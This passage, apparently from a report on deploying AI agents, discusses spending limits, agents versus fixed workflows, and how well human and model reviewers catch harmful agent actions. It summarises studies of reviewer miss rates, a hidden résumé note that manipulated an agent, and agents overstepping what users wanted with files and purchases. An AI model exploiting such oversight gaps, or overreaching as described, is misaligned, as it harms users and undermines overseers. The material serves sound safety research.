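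Suppose a fault starts at 9:59 and nobody reacts for two hours. The agent could pay out $2,000 before 10:00, $2,000 from 10:00 to 11:00, and $2,000 from 11:00 to 11:59. The loss could reach $6,000 because a two-hour period can overlap three clock hours. In general, if people take a whole number of hours T to react, the most the retailer can lose is (T + 1) × $2,000. A fault that goes unnoticed for eight hours at night could cost $18,000, so the retailer should lower the limit overnight or have an alert wake someone.

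A rolling limit, which always counts refunds from the previous 60 minutes, would reduce the two-hour bound to $4,000. A limit that refilled steadily at $2,000 an hour would not reduce it, since the agent could spend a full allowance at once and another $4,000 as it refilled over the two hours. The payment system would have to count each refund when the agent requests it, as in the example of the three transfers.

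The agent also needs a limit on each refund, because the hourly limit alone would let it send $2,000 to one person. AWS uses such a rule in its example of a refund agent, which allows any refund below $500, but that rule alone would not cap the total. Someone could also deliberately use up the hourly allowance with false claims, leaving honest customers to wait for staff. A limit per customer would make this harder.

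Under Malhotra's tests, the agent could not pay any refunds alone. It cannot take a payment back, so refunds fail the undo test. A wrong refund is also hard to see, because the customer has no reason to complain. A wrong refusal is more visible, so under the rule about visible mistakes the agent could refuse customers but not pay them. This is unfair to people who give up without complaining. A retailer that lets the agent pay has decided that it can afford to lose $6,000 and that it will find wrong refunds another way, such as having staff check a random sample.

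### Errors that fit within the budget

A budget cannot prevent an action that does severe harm on its own. Deleting the main customer database might count as a single deletion, and a reply that reveals a customer's home address uses none of the budget. The team has to deal with such actions by removing the tool, requiring approval or building a check into the software.

Many small errors can also stay within the limit. If the agent wrongly grants 2% of refunds, it loses $800 a day, or about $33 an hour, far below the $2,000 limit. An attacker who knew the limit could stay below it for months. Podala Narasimha acknowledges the underlying problem that a policy can be used to forbid actions known to be bad, but not to determine whether a permitted action is wise.

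Podala Narasimha's partial answer is a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person when its actions are not working. If an agent kept restarting a program that was failing because of a database fault, the breaker would stop it after several failed restarts, even if it had budget left. This works because the system can detect that the program is still failing. Wrong refunds give no such signal, though an alert on totals might help, for example if claims of damage doubled in a week.

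### Raising and lowering the limit

Most proposals for earned autonomy treat each kind of action separately. A good record of drafting replies shouldn't earn an agent the right to pay refunds. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets autonomy for each skill and requires evidence of competence and a recorded human decision before an increase, so an agent cannot promote itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would treat any change as an increase if it allowed even one consequential request that the old limits blocked. Removing an approval step could therefore count as an increase even if the dollar limit stayed the same.

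The record should include the agent's failures and abandoned attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a record of completed actions leaves out the proposals people rejected, which makes the agent look better than it is. It also recommends recording what people changed before they approved an action. If people approve more proposals without changes while later reversals also increase, the agent should not get more freedom, because the approvers may have stopped reading carefully.

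A clean record also has to be long enough. If an agent makes errors independently at a rate of 1%, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 actions without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 checked refunds without an error would be reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and similar evidence for a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The refund agent could build that record within days if staff had time to check it. For something an agent does once a week, 300 cases would take nearly six years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also concludes that some actions are too rare for even a perfect local record to justify more autonomy.

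Evidence about an agent may not carry over when its model, prompt or harness changes, because the old record describes a different system. Success in a sandbox may not predict success with real users, and skill at analysing a problem does not show that an agent can safely act on its analysis. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing whose agents can freely read data and edit files in the user's own directories, but need approval for every job they submit. Before allowing more autonomy, its developers would want evidence that an agent can, for instance, reliably resubmit a repaired job without human correction.

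Teams also have to choose what to measure. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes promoting agents that manage computer networks after they sustain good success rates and resolution times, and reviewing any agent whose decisions people often override. Overrides become less informative as autonomy grows, because people look at fewer decisions. A team therefore needs to keep auditing a random sample of decisions after it raises a limit. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, recommends tracking measures such as rework and the share of defects that escape notice. He argues that the quality of the checks should set the level of autonomy, so an agent rewriting a payment system that has strong tests and easy rollback might deserve more autonomy than one writing documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

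Limits should come down faster than they go up. *The Digital Apprentice* would lower them when quality falls, without waiting for a person. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme for coding agents, would rerun a fixed set of tests after a change such as a model upgrade and demote the agent if a measure got worse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period before the agent can regain its old limit, so that the limit does not move with every small change in the results.

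These rules are mostly proposals, and none of them determines what limit the retailer should choose. Suppose staff check 300 refunds from the pilot and find no errors. The support team could then ask for $4,000 an hour, which would double the two-hour bound to $12,000. The clean record would be good evidence about ordinary requests but little evidence about organised fraud, which nobody may have tried during the pilot. The retailer should agree only if the $2,000 limit is delaying genuine refunds and it could afford to lose the $12,000. If a later audit found more than a few wrong refunds, or the team changed the model, the retailer should cut the limit to $2,000 or lower the same day and raise it again only on the evidence of a new set of checked refunds.

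## When agents outperform fixed workflows

Before the retailer sets a limit for its refund agent, it has to decide whether it needs an agent. Supporters of fixed workflows think code could do most of the job, while supporters of the other three approaches usually start with an agent and restrict it. Researchers have compared agents with fixed workflows on coding, data analysis, customer service and everyday phone tasks. Neither design performs better on all of these tasks, and the results change as models improve.

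### What companies had deployed by late 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 responses, and the analysis covers the 86 about systems in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so fewer people answered each one. Among 60 deployed systems, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than 5.

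Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used preset workflows. One insurance system, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but cannot change the order. Only one team let an agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox.

Of 31 survey respondents, 74% had people check outputs and 52% used a model as a judge; some did both. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work.

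This sample shows how teams built the agents they put into use, and many said they limited the agents' freedom to keep them reliable. The sample can't show that workflows perform better, because it leaves out failed projects and most teams never ran the comparison. Of those that did, 83% preferred the agent, but a team that preferred the alternative would probably not have deployed an agent. Pan and colleagues also recruited partly through their professional networks, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old.

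### From Agentless to coding agents

In 2024 a fixed procedure could match agents at repairing software. *Agentless* (2024) describes a program in which a model finds the fault, writes a repair and checks it, always in that order. The program solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects, for $0.70 per problem, and no open-source agent did better at the time.

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, tested Agentless against five other harnesses on 100 problems from a related set, SWE-bench Verified. They used three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Four of the harnesses let the model choose every action:

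| Model | Solved by Agentless | Solved with the best of the four | Solved with the worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 39 | 63 | 22 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 23 | 51 | 42 |
| Devstral-Small | 17 | 54 | 22 |

Agents usually solved far more, but a poor match between model and harness could remove the advantage. SWE-agent performed worst of the four with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and in 95% of that pairing's failures, the run stalled, repeated useless actions or used up its budget.

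The test was somewhat unfair to Agentless, which wrote only one repair per problem and skipped its own tests. Zhao and colleagues also counted only one attempt per problem, and the limits on each run differed between harnesses. Agentless used 0.1 to 0.2 million tokens per solved problem, while the four agent harnesses used 4.3 million to 87.8 million. A team with good automatic tests could therefore run the fixed procedure first and give an agent only the problems it failed to solve.

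Developers now train models for this kind of work. Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, for example, emphasised long coding tasks and recovery from failures. According to the benchmark's difficulty ratings, 91 of the 100 problems would take a person an hour or less, but current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Few people could write out the steps of such a task in advance, because later steps depend on what went wrong in earlier ones. The choice between a workflow and an agent is harder for shorter, more regular work.

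### Rule-based work and customer service

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, gave a fixed workflow and an agent the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same tools. Across 19 tasks, the workflow averaged 64% and the agent 56%. The workflow also cost less, at $0.70 per 100 cases compared with $1.66. It won on 12 tasks, including tax rules, where it scored 50% and the agent 15%, and questions about financial reports, where it scored 75% and the agent 32%. On the tasks the agent won, it led by at most nine points.

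The workflows led partly because Kumar and colleagues spent about six weeks designing and tuning them on practice cases, while the agent used a default prompt. A company would face a similar choice, though, since it has to put its engineers' time into one design or the other. A single model call with a carefully written prompt and no tools also averaged 56%, so on many of these tasks the agent's loop added cost without improving accuracy.

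The closest task to the refund agent was a simulation of retail customer service. The agent handled 56% of cases correctly at $7.03 per 100 cases, and the workflow handled 52% at $4.75. At 1,000 requests a day, the agent would cost about $23 more per day, which a retailer would hardly notice. But its four-point lead could be due to chance, and both designs failed in more than 40% of cases, so with that model either one would have needed close supervision.

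### The effect of better models

Goedecke's argument that agents gain more than workflows from each new model now has some experimental support. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models in a general coding agent and in human-designed data-analysis systems. On one set of database questions, the designed system was more accurate than the agent with o3, from early 2025, and used fewer tokens. Over the next two models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent overtook it on both measures. On a second set, the agent needed about a quarter as many turns per question with GPT-5.6 Sol as with o3. The first comparison is imperfect because Patel and colleagues had to rebuild part of the designed system, whose full code was not public.

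Over 60% of the newest agent's mistakes came from misunderstanding the question or the data, for example by using the wrong table. Notes the agent had written in advance, after studying the databases and 12 sample questions, raised its accuracy by 19 points. A company may therefore gain more from writing down what its records mean than from prescribing the order in which an agent reads them.

Better models do not always widen an agent's lead. Gray, Yotam and Udrea (2025), in *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation*, compared two ways of repairing errors in code for designing chips. One followed a fixed loop written by experts, and the other let the model choose among tools. They tested 42 functions with three sizes of the Qwen3 model and checked the final code automatically:

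| Qwen3 model | Fixed loop | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| 30 billion | 33.5% | 42.1% |
| 235 billion | 53.5% | 55.8% |

The agent's lead over the fixed loop was widest with the middle-sized model and nearly vanished with the largest. The agent could also look up examples of correct code, which the fixed loop could not. When Gray and colleagues added examples to every prompt in the fixed loop, the loop's score with the largest model rose to 58.1%, slightly above the agent's. With the middle-sized model, the same change cut the loop's score to 19.5%, probably because the extra text distracted the model.

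A workflow can also make up for a weaker model. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini in a structured pipeline performed nearly as well as the much stronger GPT-5.6-terra did without one, although the sample was small. This matters to a company that has to use a small model because of price or privacy.

All these comparisons go out of date quickly. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent in 2024 completed 43% of a set of workplace tasks, while the best in 2026, using Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus models improved from 54.7% to 86.0% between February and July 2026 on one task, extracting tables from clinical trial documents. But agents still left most of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests long professional tasks on a computer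 screen, unfinished. A reviewer should give little weight to an old score on a similar task, whether it is high or low.

### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, with matching computing budgets. It tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models, the strongest of which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment included no fixed workflow, so its results bear on how to divide work among agents, not on whether to use an agent.

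On financial analysis, a coordinator with several agents under it raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of about 81%. The agents could study company filings, news and business operations separately. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams were also 2% to 15% worse at fixing software. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect was close to zero.

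Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures measure extra work caused by poor coordination, which the researchers inferred from the agents' transcripts, not how often final answers were wrong. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success fell from 46.6% to 37.0% for agents working separately.

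Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Current models solve well over that share on many jobs, so a team should try one agent first unless the work divides naturally into independent parts.

### Using an agent to find the workflow

Software can also automate the Imprint engineer's method of building an agent first and then moving control into code. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) did this with recurring tasks in simulated phone apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and disabling the others. An agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did each task several times. A second agent then studied the records and wrote a workflow, mostly in code, that called a model at most twice per run.

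On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the original agent succeeded 29 times. The typical workflow run cost 1/98 as much and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Each workflow paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs. *Compiled AI* (2026), which tested a similar method against direct calls to a model, puts the break-even point at about 17 transactions.

The 30 cases contained new data but no new kinds of request. When the second agent saw only one successful run, it treated some details of that run as fixed rules. Its workflows then solved only 4 of 10 alarm cases and 2 of 10 cases that involved removing songs. When it saw three runs, its workflows solved all of them. The saving was also tiny because the model was cheap. The agent cost about a quarter of a cent per run, so a company with 1,000 runs a day would save less than $3 a day. The saving would be larger with an expensive model.

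*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar system at Microsoft Azure Networking, which handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident, and people approve any changes it proposes. Once at least 10 runs have succeeded and at least 90% of those followed the same sequence of actions, the system turns the solution into a workflow that uses a model only to interpret information. After at least 50 successful runs of that workflow and a human review, code can replace the model completely.

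Over eight months, code without a model came to handle about 45% of runs, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70%. About a quarter of runs still used an agent throughout. In one case, a software update changed a command's output format and broke a workflow. The system went back to using the model until the new format had a record of successful runs. This is one company's account, with no comparison group, but it shows that a workflow can handle routine cases while an agent deals with new ones.

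### Four features that decide the choice

These results suggest four things for a reviewer to check:

| Feature | Favours a workflow | Favours an agent | Refund requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | People can list them in advance | Each step depends on what the last one revealed | Easy to list for most requests |
| Checks | Nobody can quickly tell whether a result is right | Software can test each attempt | Wrong refunds go unnoticed |
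| Variety | A few kinds of case recur | Most cases are new | A few common reasons and some unusual messages |
| Cost of an error | High, or hard to reverse | Low, or easy to reverse | Up to $500, and hard to recover |

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on customs codes for traded goods, recommends fixed stages when the stages are known in advance and rarely change. Staff could test for this with Malik's 90% rule by working through 50 past cases and recording each step. If at least 45 follow the same sequence, a workflow is probably enough. If the cases split into three or four common sequences, code can still choose among them.

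Automatic checks help both designs, but an agent can make more use of them because it can respond to a failed test by trying something different. Without checks, an agent can go wrong in more ways because it has more freedom, and it has no way to detect its mistakes.

The cost of errors can outweigh the other three features. For either design, the expected cost of a case is

c + e × L

where c is the running cost, e is the error rate and L is the average loss from an error. Suppose the refund workflow costs 5 cents per request and fails on 5% of them, but code notices each failure and passes it to staff, at a cost of $1. The expected cost is 10 cents. Suppose an agent costs 7 cents and fails on only 3%, but each failure is a wrong $40 refund. Its expected cost is $1.27. The agent makes fewer errors and still costs over 12 times as much, because its errors are the kind nobody notices.

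An agent could do better on requests that the workflow cannot handle. If staff now spend ten minutes on each unusual message, an agent could save time by drafting a decision for them to check, without making payments itself. The retailer would therefore use a workflow for routine refunds and test an agent on the rest.

### A fair comparison before choosing

A company with records of past cases can run its own test:

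1. Sample real cases, including unusual ones, and have experienced staff write down the right outcome for each. Keep some of the cases hidden until both designs are finished.
2. Build a workflow and an agent with the same model, the same tools and the same engineering time.
3. Include the current process, and a single model call if that could do the job.
4. Run every design on the hidden cases, more than once, because results vary between runs.
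5. Add up the running cost, staff time and losses from errors, and compare the totals for each kind of case.

The second step corrects the main weakness in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) adds that developers should keep the older system's normal features switched on and account for the effort of human review. Two systems that run for the same length of time can still have unequal budgets, since one may use far more tokens or staff attention. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), much of the benefit of adding memory and skills to a web agent disappeared when a plain agent could use a similar number of tokens.

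Small tests can mislead. If two designs each handle about half of their cases correctly, and each runs on a separate sample of 100, chance alone can easily produce a seven-point gap. A company would need about 1,200 cases for each design to be reasonably sure that a four-point gap was real, though it might need fewer if both designs handled the same cases. A small company may not have that many, but it could still detect a large difference. If it found none, it could choose the cheaper and simpler design.

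The company should repeat the test when it changes the model. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes software for generating robot tasks, warns that parts of a harness may become unnecessary as agents improve, so developers need to show again after every change that those parts are useful.

### What would settle the dispute

No published study has compared agents with fixed workflows across many business tasks and given both designs equal care. A convincing experiment might take 100 real tasks that vary in the four features and give equally skilled teams the same time to build each design. The teams would then run both designs on several generations of leading models and measure the full cost of errors.

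Companies would have little reason to build a workflow first if agents matched workflows at the same total cost, even on tasks with predictable steps. But if workflows remained better than agents at those tasks with each new generation of models, it would be right to start with a workflow for such tasks, however good agents became at open-ended work.

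## Whether reviewers catch harmful actions

A company that chooses to use an agent must decide how far to rely on human approval. If reviewers reliably notice harmful requests, the agent can have powerful tools as long as someone approves the dangerous calls. If reviewers often miss them, the company also needs budgets or structural limits.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. IMDA notes that it is especially likely when the system has performed reliably in the past, so it may get worse as agents improve. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many requests. A company can reduce fatigue by requiring fewer approvals, but a reviewer who sees only a few requests a day may still trust the agent too much.

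In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through automatically, often because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. These reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely report the times it works.

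### How much supervisors catch

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the controlled study closest to an approval gate. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and about 6% of the necessary ones.

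The 40% approval rate includes some actions that did little harm. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and without that action the rate falls to 32%. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. But 12 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision.

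Another group in the study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. When prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. A limit that a user can waive with one click is therefore much weaker than one the company builds into the software.

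People do worse when a problem is hidden in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience using agents did not.

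*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest detection rate. Its 303 participants worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed how an agent ranked job candidates. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of participants reported noticing anything odd. With alerts that interrupted the work when an output looked suspicious, the figure rose to 25%. These participants were trying to finish a task and nobody had asked them to look for attacks, so the result applies more to ordinary users than to staff whose job is to check.

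Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people used websites designed to manipulate them, doing eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), supervising the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. Some of the benefit may have come from the agent, which was good at avoiding such tricks.

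### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes behaviour outside the laboratory. It draws on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made by customers' agents across thousands of organisations, and on whole sessions with Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. The tool calls appear only in isolation, and the sessions all come from a single product that people use mostly for programming. Claude classified the material because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading it themselves.

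People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary.

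That is plausible, but the study did not count how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Watching also works only if the user has time to react, and the cleanup agent Malhotra described left very little time.

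Among the customers' tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement also doesn't mean that someone approved the particular action. It was less common in the most complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but this was nearly 8,000 actions in the sample.

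Anthropic argues from these findings that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, but Yan's experiment provides some independent support for the argument. In that experiment, people who approved every action still let 40% of the excessive ones through. Neither study shows that watching an agent catches more than approving each action does.

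The February figures also describe an older version of the product, which asked for approval by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so a model does most of the reviewing unless the user changes the setting.

### What an approval rate can hide

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests from a good agent deserve approval, so this rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Suppose staff review 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, a reviewer who caught half of the wrong ones would approve 99%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%. The number of wrong refunds varies from day to day, so a manager who saw only these percentages could not tell which reviewer was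 which.

People may also have done their checking before the approval prompt appeared. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. A developer who has agreed a plan with the agent and confined it to a sandbox can reasonably approve its next step at a glance.

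To measure how carefully people review requests, a company needs to count how many they approve from a set it already knows is harmful.

### Models as reviewers

Some makers of coding agents now have a second model review actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder. A model checks the rest, including terminal commands, and decides whether the user has authorised them. It checks each action quickly first, then reasons at more length about any it flagged as doubtful. If the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide what happens next.

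Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more excessive actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. It also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it leaves out excessive actions that nobody noticed. The system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

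The two tests used different actions, so the 17% being better than the 40% in Yan's experiment doesn't show whether models or people review better. Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who carefully check every action. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

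*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that a similar reviewer at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The reviewer sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from their company's work, along with invented dangerous cases, but they don't give a miss rate. The 4% block rate shows how rarely the reviewer gets in the way, but not how many harmful actions it misses.

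In its announcement, OpenAI reports that the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the actions that need permission to go outside the sandbox, and that sessions with it stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The figures above all come from the systems' makers. Outside researchers have begun to test such systems, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports better decisions when the reviewing model is given an explicit statement of what the user authorised.

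If a model handled the easy cases, people might pay more attention to each of the rest. Yan also tested this with a third group, in which a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent people the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. People in this group approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18. The sessions took only about 11 minutes, so they can't show whether fewer prompts would help someone who reviews all day.

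Even when it works as intended, this kind of reviewer could approve a refund for a false claim, because it judges whether the user authorised the action, and the customer did ask for the money. The retailer would need a reviewer that compares the claim with the order and the refund policy, and code could do most of that.

### What an approval request should show

IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short and state the risk is sound, but a request can be too short. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer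 saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

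Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests and refused about one in seven legitimate ones.

Hossain and colleagues also let the software that traced the files' contents block actions without asking anyone. In tests with a small open model under attack, this reduced the number of runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 of 120 to 6, while the number of ordinary tasks it completed fell only from 104 of 120 to 100. These results favour structural limits wherever code can recognise the violation, with people judging the cases that code can't.

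A good request therefore states the consequence in a sentence or two and lets the reviewer open the evidence behind it. Tencent's CodeBuddy similarly explains complicated commands. In IMDA's example, it says that a command will make a compressed backup of a database without changing the original. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action. For a large refund, the request might read: "Pay $180 for a lamp reported as damaged. The customer sent no photograph, and this is their third claim since May. The payment cannot be reversed."

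Clearer presentation can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. For high-risk actions, IMDA's suggestion of a written reason might counter this because reviewers would need to find a basis for their decision, though they could also learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

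### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends that companies monitor how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Few rejections or changes may mean reviewers are approving everything, and very quick responses may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. Companies can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, and train reviewers to recognise an agent's common mistakes, such as relying on an outdated policy.

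Override rates have the same weakness as approval rates, since a perfect reviewer would reject only 2% of refunds if only 2% were wrong. Response times may be more useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their confidence was about the same either way, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little.

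A company can check reviewers more directly by mixing in a few requests it knows are wrong and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, the share of hidden defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the rise. Any extra care may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional training would do less than regular test cases.

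### Thirty seconds for each refund

If staff spent 30 seconds on each of the retailer's 1,000 daily refund requests, the reviews would take 8 hours and 20 minutes a day, which is more than one full-time job. The earlier designs assumed two minutes per request. Thirty seconds is close to the median time that Hossain's volunteers took when they had all the facts, and it leaves no time to phone a customer or study a photograph.

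If staff time costs $25 an hour, these reviews cost about $208 a day. If the agent wrongly grants 2% of requests, it loses $800 a day without review. Reviewers who caught 60% of the wrong refunds, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, would save $480 of that. They would need to catch at least 26% to cover their own cost. If they also refused 6% of valid requests, as Yan's participants did, they would turn down nearly 60 honest customers a day.

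Reviewing only refunds above $50 is a better use of reviewers' time. The earlier example has 200 of these a day, averaging $120, so errors in 2% of them would cost $480. Checking all 200 would take 1 hour and 40 minutes and cost about $42, and catching 60% of the errors would save $288. Checking the other 800 requests would take another 6 hours and 40 minutes, cost $167 and save $192. That gain of $25 a day would hardly justify refusing more honest customers.

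With the $50 gate, the retailer would lose about $512 a day: $320 from small refunds that nobody checks and $192 from large ones that staff wrongly approve. A gate can therefore reduce ordinary, affordable losses. But it would not protect well against an action that could ruin the company, because even a 10% chance of approving it would be too high.

### Testing reviewers on rare harm

Participants in these experiments saw a much higher proportion of harmful requests than reviewers see at work. Half of the requests in Hossain's study were harmful, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's were excessive. Staff who see one wrong refund in 50, or one serious attack in a year, might catch a much smaller share of them than the participants did. But they might instead do better than the volunteers, because they know the work and have to answer for their mistakes.

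Researchers could test this with a company whose staff already review agents' actions. For three months, one randomly chosen group of staff would decide whether to approve every action, and another would do so only for consequential ones. For a third group, a model would review the actions under a firm spending limit, and staff would audit a sample afterwards. The researchers would plant one harmful request among every 200. If a planted action got through review, the software would cancel it before it did damage. The researchers would compare the harm each arrangement let through, the legitimate requests it refused and the staff time it used.

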